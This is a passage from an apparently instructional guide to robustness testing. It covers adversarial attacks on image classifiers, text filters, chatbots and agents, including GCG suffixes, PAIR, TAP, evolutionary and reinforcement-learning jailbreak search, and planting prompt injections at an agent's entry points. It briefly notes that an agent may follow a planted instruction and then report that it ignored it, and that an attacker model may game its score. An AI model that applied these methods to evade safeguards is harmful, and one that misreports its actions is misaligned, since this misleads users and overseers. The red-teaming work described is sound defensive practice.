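**APGD-T** uses the same search but aims at one wrong class at a time, starting with the most likely ones. Its loss for a target class $t$ is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this fraction unchanged, so the trick that stops cross-entropy doesn't work here. For the logits 6, 4, 1 and 0, with the second class as the target, the loss is −2/5.5, or about −0.36, before and after.

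**FAB-T** is a minimum-distance attack. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, moves to the estimated boundary between two classes, and then moves back towards the original image to make the change smaller.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image, keeps a change if the loss improves, and makes the squares smaller as the attack proceeds.

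How much each part of AutoAttack adds depends on the model. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoAttack with different parts switched on, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. On a network with ordinary gradients, APGD-CE alone had a success rate of 28.6% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Adding APGD-T raised the rate to 32.2%. Adding FAB-T and Square Attack as well left it at 32.2% but raised the average number of network computations per image from 1,440 to 6,683. Two other networks with ordinary gradients showed much the same pattern.

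The fourth network used k-winners-take-all, a defence that masks gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests, one white-box attack had no noticeable effect on this defence. On the fourth network, APGD-CE had a success rate of 64.3%. Adding APGD-T raised it to 75.6%, adding FAB-T made no difference, and adding Square Attack raised it to 86.5%.

Melis and colleagues recommend using only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models, and the full set of attacks when the tester suspects masked gradients. The tester often can't tell in advance which case applies. A reasonable compromise is to run Square Attack on a few hundred of the images that survive both APGD attacks. If it breaks many of them, the gradients are probably masked and the whole test set needs the full set of attacks.

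Running the full set on the top two CIFAR-10 models took about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor, according to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces CR Attack, which works like PGD aimed at one wrong class after another, but lets the search temporarily go outside the budget. For the first 10 of every 30 steps, the limit rises from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+\alpha$, which can help the search get past a region where it would otherwise stall. At every step, the attack also clips a copy of the image to the real budget, and it counts a success only if the model misclassifies that copy.

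CR Attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models, while running the network about one thirty-eighth as many times. The difference was usually 0.2 points or less, and the largest in the published table was 0.71. For one network, Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on 18 images that only CR Attack had broken. AutoAttack never broke 10 of them, so luck does not fully explain the difference.

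AutoAttack therefore does nearly as well as the best current gradient attacks against models trained in the usual way to resist attacks. This may not hold for other defences, because all 105 models came from RobustBench, a public ranking that excludes many of the defences on which gradient attacks fail.

### The RobustBench records

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank image classifiers by robust accuracy and publish many of the models. They generally accept only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at run time, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. AutoAttack supplies the standard result, and a successful adaptive attack can replace it with a lower one. These are the highest figures in the published model collection:

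| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | February 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | December 2023 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Ordinary networks in the same collection score 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under these attacks. In late 2020 the best $\ell_\infty$ figure on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 65.87%, and it rose by about eight points over the next four years. Progress on the ranking then seems to have stalled, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 analysis of the ranked models, lists no CIFAR-10 model from after 2024.

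Sources differ on which model holds the CIFAR-10 record. Bunzel ranks first a model that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and uses MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations inside an already trained network. RobustBench ranks what appears to be the same model second, with 73.10%. Neither source explains the difference, but a stronger attack could account for it, since Croce and colleagues aim to list the lowest known figure in RobustBench. *MeanSparse* (2024) also reports an adaptive attack on a smaller network. The method still improved robustness in that test, but by less than it had under ordinary PGD.

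Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same design and found an average accuracy loss of between 4 and 14 points, depending on the images and the budget. This loss is the quantity $z$ in Raff and colleagues' rule for deciding whether a robust model is worth having.

### Black-box attacks

A transfer attack prepares the image on a substitute model, which can be a public model for the same task or one that the attacker trains on the target's answers. Running PGD on several substitutes at once makes the result less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. With public substitutes, the search needs no queries to the target, and testing each finished image takes only one. Training a substitute on the target's answers often takes thousands of queries.

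If the system returns scores, Square Attack can use them to search directly for adversarial images. A typical budget is 5,000 queries per image. In Pan and colleagues' tests on one robust CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack used an average of 3,873 queries per image and left the network 74.05% accurate, compared with 67.73% under all four attacks. Most of the queries went to images that it never broke. If each of those used all 5,000 queries, the images it did break took about 900 each on average.

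If the system returns only a label, HopSkipJump is a common choice. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and reduces its distance from the original. Each round has three stages:

1. Repeated halving finds a point on the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original where the label changes.
2. Small random changes around that point show which directions give the wrong label. Averaging them, with a minus sign for those that give the right label, yields an estimate of the gradient.
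3. A step in the estimated direction takes the image further into the wrong class, so that the next round can find a closer point.

The second stage uses most of the queries. If the first round tries 100 random directions and round $t$ tries $100\sqrt{t}$, ten rounds use about 2,250 queries in this stage alone. Long runs can use tens of thousands of queries. When a large visible change is acceptable, label-only attacks can need far fewer, as RayS did against the commercial filter for sexual content.

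In the image-moderation sheet above, the filter shows the spammer only whether a picture was posted, so Square Attack, which needs scores, won't work. About half of the randomly changed images that HopSkipJump submits would be blocked, so the first 140 would use up the allowance of 70 flagged uploads. A spammer who can run public image models should therefore start with a transfer attack, perhaps followed by a short search that avoids blocked uploads.

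A white-box tester should also run black-box attacks, in case the model masks its gradients. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who knows a defence hides its gradients can recover useful ones by querying it for labels.

### What small-norm tests miss

A real attacker may not need to keep the change small. A patch attack changes the pixels in one small region by any amount and leaves the rest alone. A classifier that withstands a change of 4/255 to every pixel can still fail because of a sticker in one corner. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. To adapt PGD to patches, only the projection has to change, so that it resets every pixel outside the patch to its original value.

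A printed object has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The standard method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average loss over many simulated photographs:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim\Psi}\big[L(f(\psi(x')),y)\big]$$

Each $\psi$ is a random change such as a rotation, a shift in brightness or a different background, and $\Psi$ is the collection the attack draws from. At every step the attack draws several changes, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a toy turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle from many angles. The simulation leaves out some effects of printers and cameras, so the tester still has to make the object, photograph it under the conditions in the threat model and count the errors. The same averaging helps the attack against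 defences that randomly transform the input, which the section on adaptive attacks covers.

Rotations and shifts are easier to test because they depend on only three numbers, the angle and the two distances. With 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, a tester can try all 775 versions of an image. This search needs no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't hinder it, but it can miss errors that lie between grid points. A small $\ell_\infty$ budget can exclude even shifts that a person would hardly notice, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some values from 0 to 1.

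Training a model to resist small changes doesn't always help it with other kinds of change, and can make it less accurate on them. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model was 74.4% accurate, while three models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Such training does help on average over many kinds of corruption. But Talluri describes tests of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks fell below random guessing.

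Images are also a way into multimodal language models, which accept pictures along with text. With white-box access, the tester picks a reply that the model shouldn't give and uses PGD to change the picture so that this reply becomes more likely:

$$\min_{x'}\;-\log p\,(\text{reply}\mid x',\text{prompt})$$

Pixel values vary in steps small enough for PGD to treat them as continuous, so they are easier to search over than words. A small perturbation budget matters only if the image has to look innocent to someone. A user attempting a jailbreak can upload pure noise, while an attacker who puts a prompt injection on a shopping site needs an image that won't deter the site's visitors. An attacker can also skip optimisation and write an instruction in the image in plain letters, which a test that only adds faint noise doesn't cover.

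### Certified robustness

Certificates, the proofs introduced earlier, complement attacks by bounding robust accuracy from the other side. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have certificates:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Better attacks lower the upper figure and better proofs raise the lower one.

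The linear classifier makes the idea simple: a margin of 0.2 guarantees that no $\ell_2$ change below about 0.145 can flip the label. The exact solvers and bounding methods described earlier do something similar for small or specially trained networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, works for larger ones. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class receives at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, then no $\ell_2$ change smaller than

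$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, a share of 80% gives a radius of about 0.21 and a share of 99% gives about 0.58. The tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.95. More noise would allow a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

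A certificate covers only the norm for which it was proved. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees safety against an $\ell_\infty$ change of only about 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, and a third of one brightness step on a 224-by-224 colour image. Patches and rotations need their own proofs. With smoothing, the certificate applies to the majority vote and not to the original network, so the operator has to deploy the vote, which takes thousands of runs per image. Certificates for the test images don't guarantee safety for future uploads, which each need their own. Verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established ones.

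For most deployed classifiers, the certified figure will be low or unavailable, so the test will depend mainly on attacks. The table gives a starting point for each kind of access.

| Access or permitted change | Starting attack | What a failed attack leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | AutoAttack, in each norm and at each budget in the threat model | Attacks adapted to this system's defences; other norms; large visible changes |
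| Scores only | Square Attack, up to the query budget | What gradients would find; attackers with more queries |
| Labels only | Transfer from public models, then HopSkipJump if the query budget allows | Substitutes closer to the real model; longer searches |
| One submission per image | Transfer from several public models at once | Weaknesses that the public models don't share |
| Patch or printed object, with gradients | PGD on the average loss over simulated views, then real photographs | Positions, lighting and cameras outside the trial |
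| Rotations and shifts, with any access | Every combination on a grid | Values between grid points; rotation combined with other changes |
| Picture given to a language model, with gradients | PGD towards a forbidden reply | Other forbidden replies; instructions written in the picture |

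## Choosing attacks for text inputs

An image attack can change a pixel's value in small steps, but text doesn't allow such small changes. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between "film" and "movie". The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because the model has gradients with respect to these numbers, a tester can run PGD on the embeddings. However, the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, and rounding it to the nearest ones may undo the attack.

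Exhaustive search is infeasible because a 32,000-token vocabulary gives about $10^{90}$ ways to fill 20 positions. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. Adding "not" to a review can reverse its meaning, while rewording the whole review may preserve it.

A text classifier, such as a spam or moderation filter, gives each text one of a few labels. An attack on it changes a text that it labels correctly, and the changed text must still deserve the same label, since otherwise the classifier has made no mistake. But when the target is a language model that writes replies or acts through tools, the attacker can usually write anything. Many products put a classifier in front of a language model, and the attacker then needs a single text that gets past the classifier and still works on the model.

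### Character edits

The simplest attacks on a classifier change the spelling. They swap letters, insert spaces, replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet or add invisible characters. A person still reads the same word, but the tokenizer splits it into different tokens, which the classifier may rarely have seen in training. The perturbation budget is usually a limit on edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Changing "film" to "flim" takes two edits.

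*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) notes that a filter can't simply reject unusual characters, because honest users mix alphabets too. Many products instead convert the text to a standard form first. That step belongs inside the system boundary, because an edit that defeats the classifier alone may disappear during the conversion. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, cite a study in which invisible characters, lookalike letters and computed word changes got past widely used filters in up to 100% of attempts. That figure is the attacker's best result rather than a typical one, but these edits take almost no effort to try.

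### Word substitution

Word-substitution attacks replace words with others of similar meaning. TextFooler, a typical example, needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* describes the attack's two stages.

The first stage finds the words that matter most. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the score for the right label falls:

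$$I_i=F_y(X)-F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here $F_y(X)$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$ on the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. If a classifier gives a film review a score of 0.90 for "negative", and the score drops to 0.60 without the word "dull", "dull" has an importance of 0.30. When a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score. It does not replace common words such as "the" and "when", because doing so tends to break the grammar.

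The second stage works through the list, starting with the most important word:

1. TextFooler looks up as many as 50 words whose embeddings are close to that of the original word, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
2. It keeps only the candidates that are the same part of speech.
3. It puts each candidate into the text and drops those that make the whole sentence too different from the original, according to a second model that compares sentences.
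4. It submits the remaining versions to the classifier. If any version gets a wrong label, the attack ends with the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the right label's score most and moves on to the next word.

This search is greedy, meaning that it settles one word before moving to the next. With five replacements for each of ten words, there are $6^{10}$ versions of the text, about 60 million, and the second stage tries at most 50 of them. The search can therefore miss two replacements that work only together.

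Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, took the candidates from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their attack ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. To find replacements, it shows BERT the whole sentence with the original word still in place, because a masked word in "I like the cat" could just as well be "dog". BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary. Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT models trained for four tasks:

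| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Queries per text, TextFooler | Queries per text, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 357 | 213 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 743 | 273 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1,134 | 454 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 4,403 | 1,558 |

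Ranking alone takes about one query per word, nearly half of BERT-Attack's queries on the film reviews. These classifiers are several years old, but small models of the same family still help protect newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined several prompt-injection filters, and all those with a published design were BERT models with extra training.

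Neither attack works directly on a filter that only blocks or delivers a message. Removing one word rarely changes that decision, so the ranking stage gives almost no information about which words matter. The tester can instead use a transfer attack, which creates examples against a substitute classifier and then tries them on the filter. TextFooler may be a poor choice for this, because its examples transferred worst among the three attacks compared in *Elephant in the Room* (2020).

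A newer option is to have a language model reword the whole text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does this to attack classifiers built by giving a language model a written instruction. Rewording can change the sentence structure, which single-word replacements can't do, but it also makes it more important to check that the text still means the same thing.

### Has the meaning survived?

Low accuracy after an attack is evidence of a weakness only if the altered texts still deserve their original labels. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sets out four kinds of constraint that an attack on text may have to meet. The altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original spelling, and not make a reader suspect tampering. Which apply depends on the threat model. For example, the constraint on suspicion doesn't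 apply to pirated documents, because people who download them don't care whether someone has altered them, as long as they can read them.

Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and an attack based on a genetic algorithm against these constraints. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. People shown altered and original sentences from film reviews in random order could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

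To see how many successes depended on these faults, Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's checks. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, thresholds they had chosen by asking people, and added the grammar checker. People then agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. On five collections of texts, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. The word threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate rose to 52.9–87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

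This shows that most of the original successes relied on loose constraints, but careful rewording may still fool the classifiers. A strict threshold also rejects good replacements that score below it, and TextFooler's greedy search tries few combinations of the rest. The low success rates therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, as any failed attack does.

The same work shows why attacks must be compared under identical constraints. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm. When both used TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic algorithm did better in both cases, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

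Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words replaced by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". These figures may somewhat understate how many replacements fit, because software identified the senses, and a word that the dictionary doesn't list as a synonym can still fit. They also don't show how often the label changed.

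In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. People gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the recorded label for about 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Results varied widely by attack. People's labels matched the original for 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly different from the 88.78% for unaltered reviews. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4%, close to chance, for two others. People recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer.

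A review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative, so TextFooler's good result here need not contradict Morris and colleagues. Changes in meaning can matter more in other tasks. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly. One faulty replacement turned a "mechanical" engineer into a "mechanised" one. A validity check on film reviews therefore can't be carried over to a fraud or moderation filter.

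For a deployed classifier, the tester should show people a random sample of the altered texts that fooled it, mixed with unaltered texts as a baseline. These people shouldn't have seen the originals. If an attack changes the label on 80 of 100 messages and people judge 28% of those 80 invalid, about 58 successes remain. That number may be too low because the search stopped at the first text that changed the label, valid or not, so the tester should rerun the invalid cases with tighter constraints.

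A very cautious attack can make a system look more robust than it is. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports a small test in which mild word replacements, changes in spacing and a short harmless phrase rarely got a message past a spam filter. The paper rightly does not conclude that such filters are robust.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks on language models that generate text or take actions differ mainly in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer meant the model to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model will read while working for an honest user. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

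In a jailbreak test, the tester controls the user's messages and can respond to what the model writes. In a prompt injection test, the tester controls only the planted text and doesn't change the system's instructions or the user's request. An attacker who plants text in a web page rarely knows what the visitor will ask for, so the same text has to work with several requests.

Since a jailbreak has no perturbation budget, the tester has to rule out trivial successes in advance. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but it gives the user nothing they didn't already have.

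### A loop of four steps

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop:

1. **Propose** one or more candidate texts.
2. **Score** each one by running it on the target and measuring how close it came to the attacker's goal.
3. **Select** the most promising candidates.
4. **Update** whatever produces the candidates, and start again.

PGD also fits this description, since it uses the gradient to propose one candidate per round. For text, an attack needs a score that shows more than success or failure, such as the probability of a particular reply or a rating from 1 to 10. Otherwise, every candidate before the first success gets the same score, and the search is no better than random guessing. The loop takes four main forms, which differ in where the proposals come from and what the tester has to pay for.

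### Gradient-guided token search

The standard white-box attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a string of tokens, the suffix, to the attacker's request and alters it one token at a time. Its score is the loss on a reply chosen in advance, as in the attack on pictures above, written out token by token:

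$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $t_1,\dots,t_T$ are the tokens of the chosen reply. This reply is usually only an opening in which the model agrees to help, on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply. That assumption can fail, so a low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak.

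At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate what would happen to the loss if token $v$ replaced the token at position $r$:

$$L(x_{r\leftarrow v})-L(x)\approx(e_v-e_{x_r})\cdot\nabla_{e_{x_r}}L$$

where $e_v$ and $e_{x_r}$ are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. GCG shortlists the tokens with the largest predicted fall at each position and draws single-token replacements from the shortlists. It then runs the model on each of these to get the exact loss, and keeps the best.

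The prediction can mislead, because it is reliable only for small changes and the distance between two tokens may be large. *TAO-Attack* (2026) explains that the ranking doesn't separate how far a replacement moves the embedding from whether it moves it in the right direction. Suppose the gradient is $(-1, 0)$. A replacement that shifts the embedding by $(0.5, 0)$ has a predicted fall in loss of 0.5, and one that shifts it by $(0.6, 3)$ has a predicted fall of 0.6. GCG ranks the second one higher, although it moves the embedding mostly at right angles to the gradient, into a region where the gradient may be quite different. Running the model on the shortlist exposes the bad candidates in it, but any good replacement that the ranking left out is still missed.

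With its original settings, GCG tried 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens. The attack requires access to the model's parameters. A tester without that access can run it on an open model and submit the resulting suffix to the target. GCG can also minimise the total loss over several requests and several models to produce one suffix for all of them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reduces the computation by predicting the gradient instead of computing it, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

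Researchers disagree about how useful this kind of attack is. Rando and colleagues call such searches extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say they tend to produce gibberish. Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. More recent results are better. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, starting from a library of 33 existing methods. The target was an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With equal computation, the best existing method got 19 of 40 harmful requests classified as safe, and the best new method got 32.

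The agents had developed that algorithm on the model they were attacking. In a second experiment, they instead developed algorithms on unrelated models, then used them for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best one succeeded in 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The goal was only to make the model output a particular word, which is easier to optimise for than a series of actions. Still, a white-box test that uses only the original GCG is now out of date. A tester who wants an agent to improve the attack should also give it the earlier methods. With only GCG and internet access, the same agent got the loss on a practice task down to 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library of earlier methods.

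### Search led by an attacker model

When the tester sees only the target's replies, a second language model can write the attack prompts. Chao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with PAIR, a method for jailbreaking models in about twenty queries. An attacker model writes a prompt for a given goal, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker model then uses the prompt, answer and score to write an improved version. TAP, from the same year, follows several lines of attack at once. In each round it writes variations on the prompts kept from the previous round, drops any that no longer fit the goal, sends the rest to the target, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

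Evolutionary search keeps a larger collection of past attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model receives a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and the target's outputs, and writes eight new candidates. A critic model rates each result from 1 to 10. The program files the candidates in a grid by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps the best in each cell. A short, unusual candidate can therefore stay in the grid even if a longer one scores higher, and may lead to a better attack later. Nasr and colleagues don't think the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

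These methods don't need the target's parameters or probabilities, and they produce readable text, which a filter for gibberish won't catch. The tester pays for the attacker model, the critic and every run of the target. The attacker model may also refuse to write attacks or keep reusing familiar tricks.

### Reinforcement learning

In an evolutionary search, the attacker model stays the same and only its input changes. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, by making whatever earned a high score more likely next time. In the set-up of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model makes five attempts in a session and sees the target's output and a score after each. The session counts as good as its best attempt. The program runs 32 sessions for each test case and compares them with one another:

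$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_{32})}{\text{standard deviation}(s_1,\dots,s_{32})}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of session $i$. Training makes texts from sessions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and texts from sessions with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 32 sessions fail with the same score, the attacker model can't learn from them, which is another reason to use a fine-grained score. Against one defence, the attacker model failed at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved them quickly. Stopping the test before then would have made the defence look strong.

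One pass over a single test case takes 160 runs of the target. Training requires many passes, as well as hardware for updating the attacker model. Reinforcement learning can work with the target's replies alone, but the scores in these experiments included the probability the target gave to a chosen text, and many commercial services don't reveal such probabilities.

An attacker model can also learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. In one experiment, the model learned to repeat a string many times because this made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score, but testers learned nothing about the defence. Testers should therefore read a sample of the highest-scoring attacks before they count any as successes.

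### Human red-teaming

People can run the same loop by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and \$20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote a text, and the software inserted it into the result of a tool that an agent was using. The participants then watched the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so shorter attacks scored higher. The participants beat every challenge.

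Evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of a selection of these cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. But this compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical tester does better. Rando and colleagues think people have an advantage because many successful attacks rely on things that are hard to optimise, such as a long conversation, an assumed role or ordinary social pressure.

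Human testers need only a user's access, but they do better if they know how the defence works. They are expensive and slow, and their results depend on their skill. Srivastava and colleagues add that manual tests are hard to repeat often or on a large scale. It makes sense for people to find new kinds of attack and for a program to produce variations on them.

The query budget may determine which form is possible. The sheet for the customer-support agent above allowed 20 conversations of 30 messages. If each attempt needs a fresh conversation, that is enough for one PAIR run of 20 queries or two full rounds of evolutionary search with eight candidates, but far too little for reinforcement learning. The tester should therefore search on a copy without these limits and retry the best results within the 20 conversations. A human tester can get more from the allowance by using all 30 messages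 of a conversation to try to persuade the agent.

### What fixed prompt collections can show

Testing with a published collection takes less work. HarmBench, for example, contains requests for harmful help, such as writing phishing emails. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates agents that work with email, a chat service or travel bookings. It pairs an honest user's task with an attacker's task and includes ready-made attacks.

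These collections make good regression tests, which check that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. The operator runs the same prompts on every new version and looks for attacks that used to fail and now succeed. Since the prompts don't change, a difference between versions can't come from the choice of attacks, though it may come from chance if the model's answers vary. The operator should add every successful attack from its own tests and from real incidents. The collection should also include honest requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.

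A good result on a fixed collection of prompts doesn't show that the system is robust. The developer may have trained the model on those prompts or similar ones, and the prompts may have been written for older models. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's built-in attacks on two defences and saw success rates as low as 1%, but their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time (discussed in the section after next).

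A collection may also cover the wrong subject or language. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that testing a bank's chatbot requires questions about banking. They describe a Chinese-language benchmark that revealed weaknesses that English ones missed. They also cite a study in which automatically generated tests revealed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed suites.

The goals in a collection stay useful even when its attacks are out of date. A tester can keep AgentDojo's simulated workplace, tasks and success checks, and replace only the planted text with attack text found by a search. Nasr and colleagues did this with 80 cases from three AgentDojo settings.

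### Where untrusted text reaches an agent

An agent reads text from many sources besides its user, and the tester needs a list of them. Incoming emails, web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations and product reviews are obvious entry points. Less obvious ones include file names, error messages, descriptions of third-party tools, notes the agent saved in an earlier session, messages from other agents, and text inside images.

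For each entry point, the tester should record who can write there, whether the agent reads it without being asked, and what the agent can do afterwards. A product review that anyone can post is a serious risk if the agent can issue refunds or send customers' addresses, but a much smaller one if the agent can only summarise the review. Saved notes need a longer test, because an attacker may plant text days before the agent acts on it.

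The best evidence that an attack succeeded is what the agent did. If the attacker wanted the agent to email them a customer's address, the tester looks in the outbox for a message to the attacker that contains the address. AgentDojo's software likewise checks the state of the simulated workplace after the agent stops. This avoids most of the errors that a judge model makes when deciding whether a text is harmful. It also catches attacks that the agent's own account would hide, since an agent may carry out a suspicious instruction and then report that it ignored it.

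The check has to cover every way the attack could reach its goal. An agent might put the address into a web link instead of an email, and a check on the outbox would miss that. Some attacks involve no forbidden action, such as planted text that makes the agent give its user false advice, so someone still has to judge the reply. The tester should also record whether the agent finished the user's task, because a user is less likely to notice an attack when the work gets done. These tests need a copy of the system with invented customers and accounts, so that a successful attack does no damage.

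The table lists a first set of attacks for each kind of system and access.

| System and access | First attacks | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, scores visible | Character edits; TextFooler and BERT-Attack with fixed constraints; rewording by a language model | The label changes, and people still give the original one |
| Text classifier, decision only | Character edits; texts prepared on substitute classifiers; rewording by a language model | As above |
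| Chatbot, parameters available | A recent successor to GCG; evolutionary search; human testers | The reply contains what the developer's written rules forbid |
| Chatbot, replies only | PAIR or TAP; suffixes prepared on open models; long conversations by human testers | As above |
| Agent, attacker is the user | Evolutionary search on a test copy; long conversations by human testers | Records show the forbidden action, such as a refund |
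| Agent, attacker plants text | Planted text at each entry point with several user requests; evolutionary search on a test copy; human testers | Records show the attacker's action, by any route |
| New version of a tested system | The fixed collection of past attacks and honest requests, then a fresh search | An old attack works again, or an honest request fails |

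## Choosing attacks for tabular inputs

Each row of a table describes something real, such as a loan applicant, a payment or a program. An attack can change every pixel of an image slightly and still produce an image, but slightly changing every field of a record often produces a description of something that could not exist.

### Why image attacks fail on records

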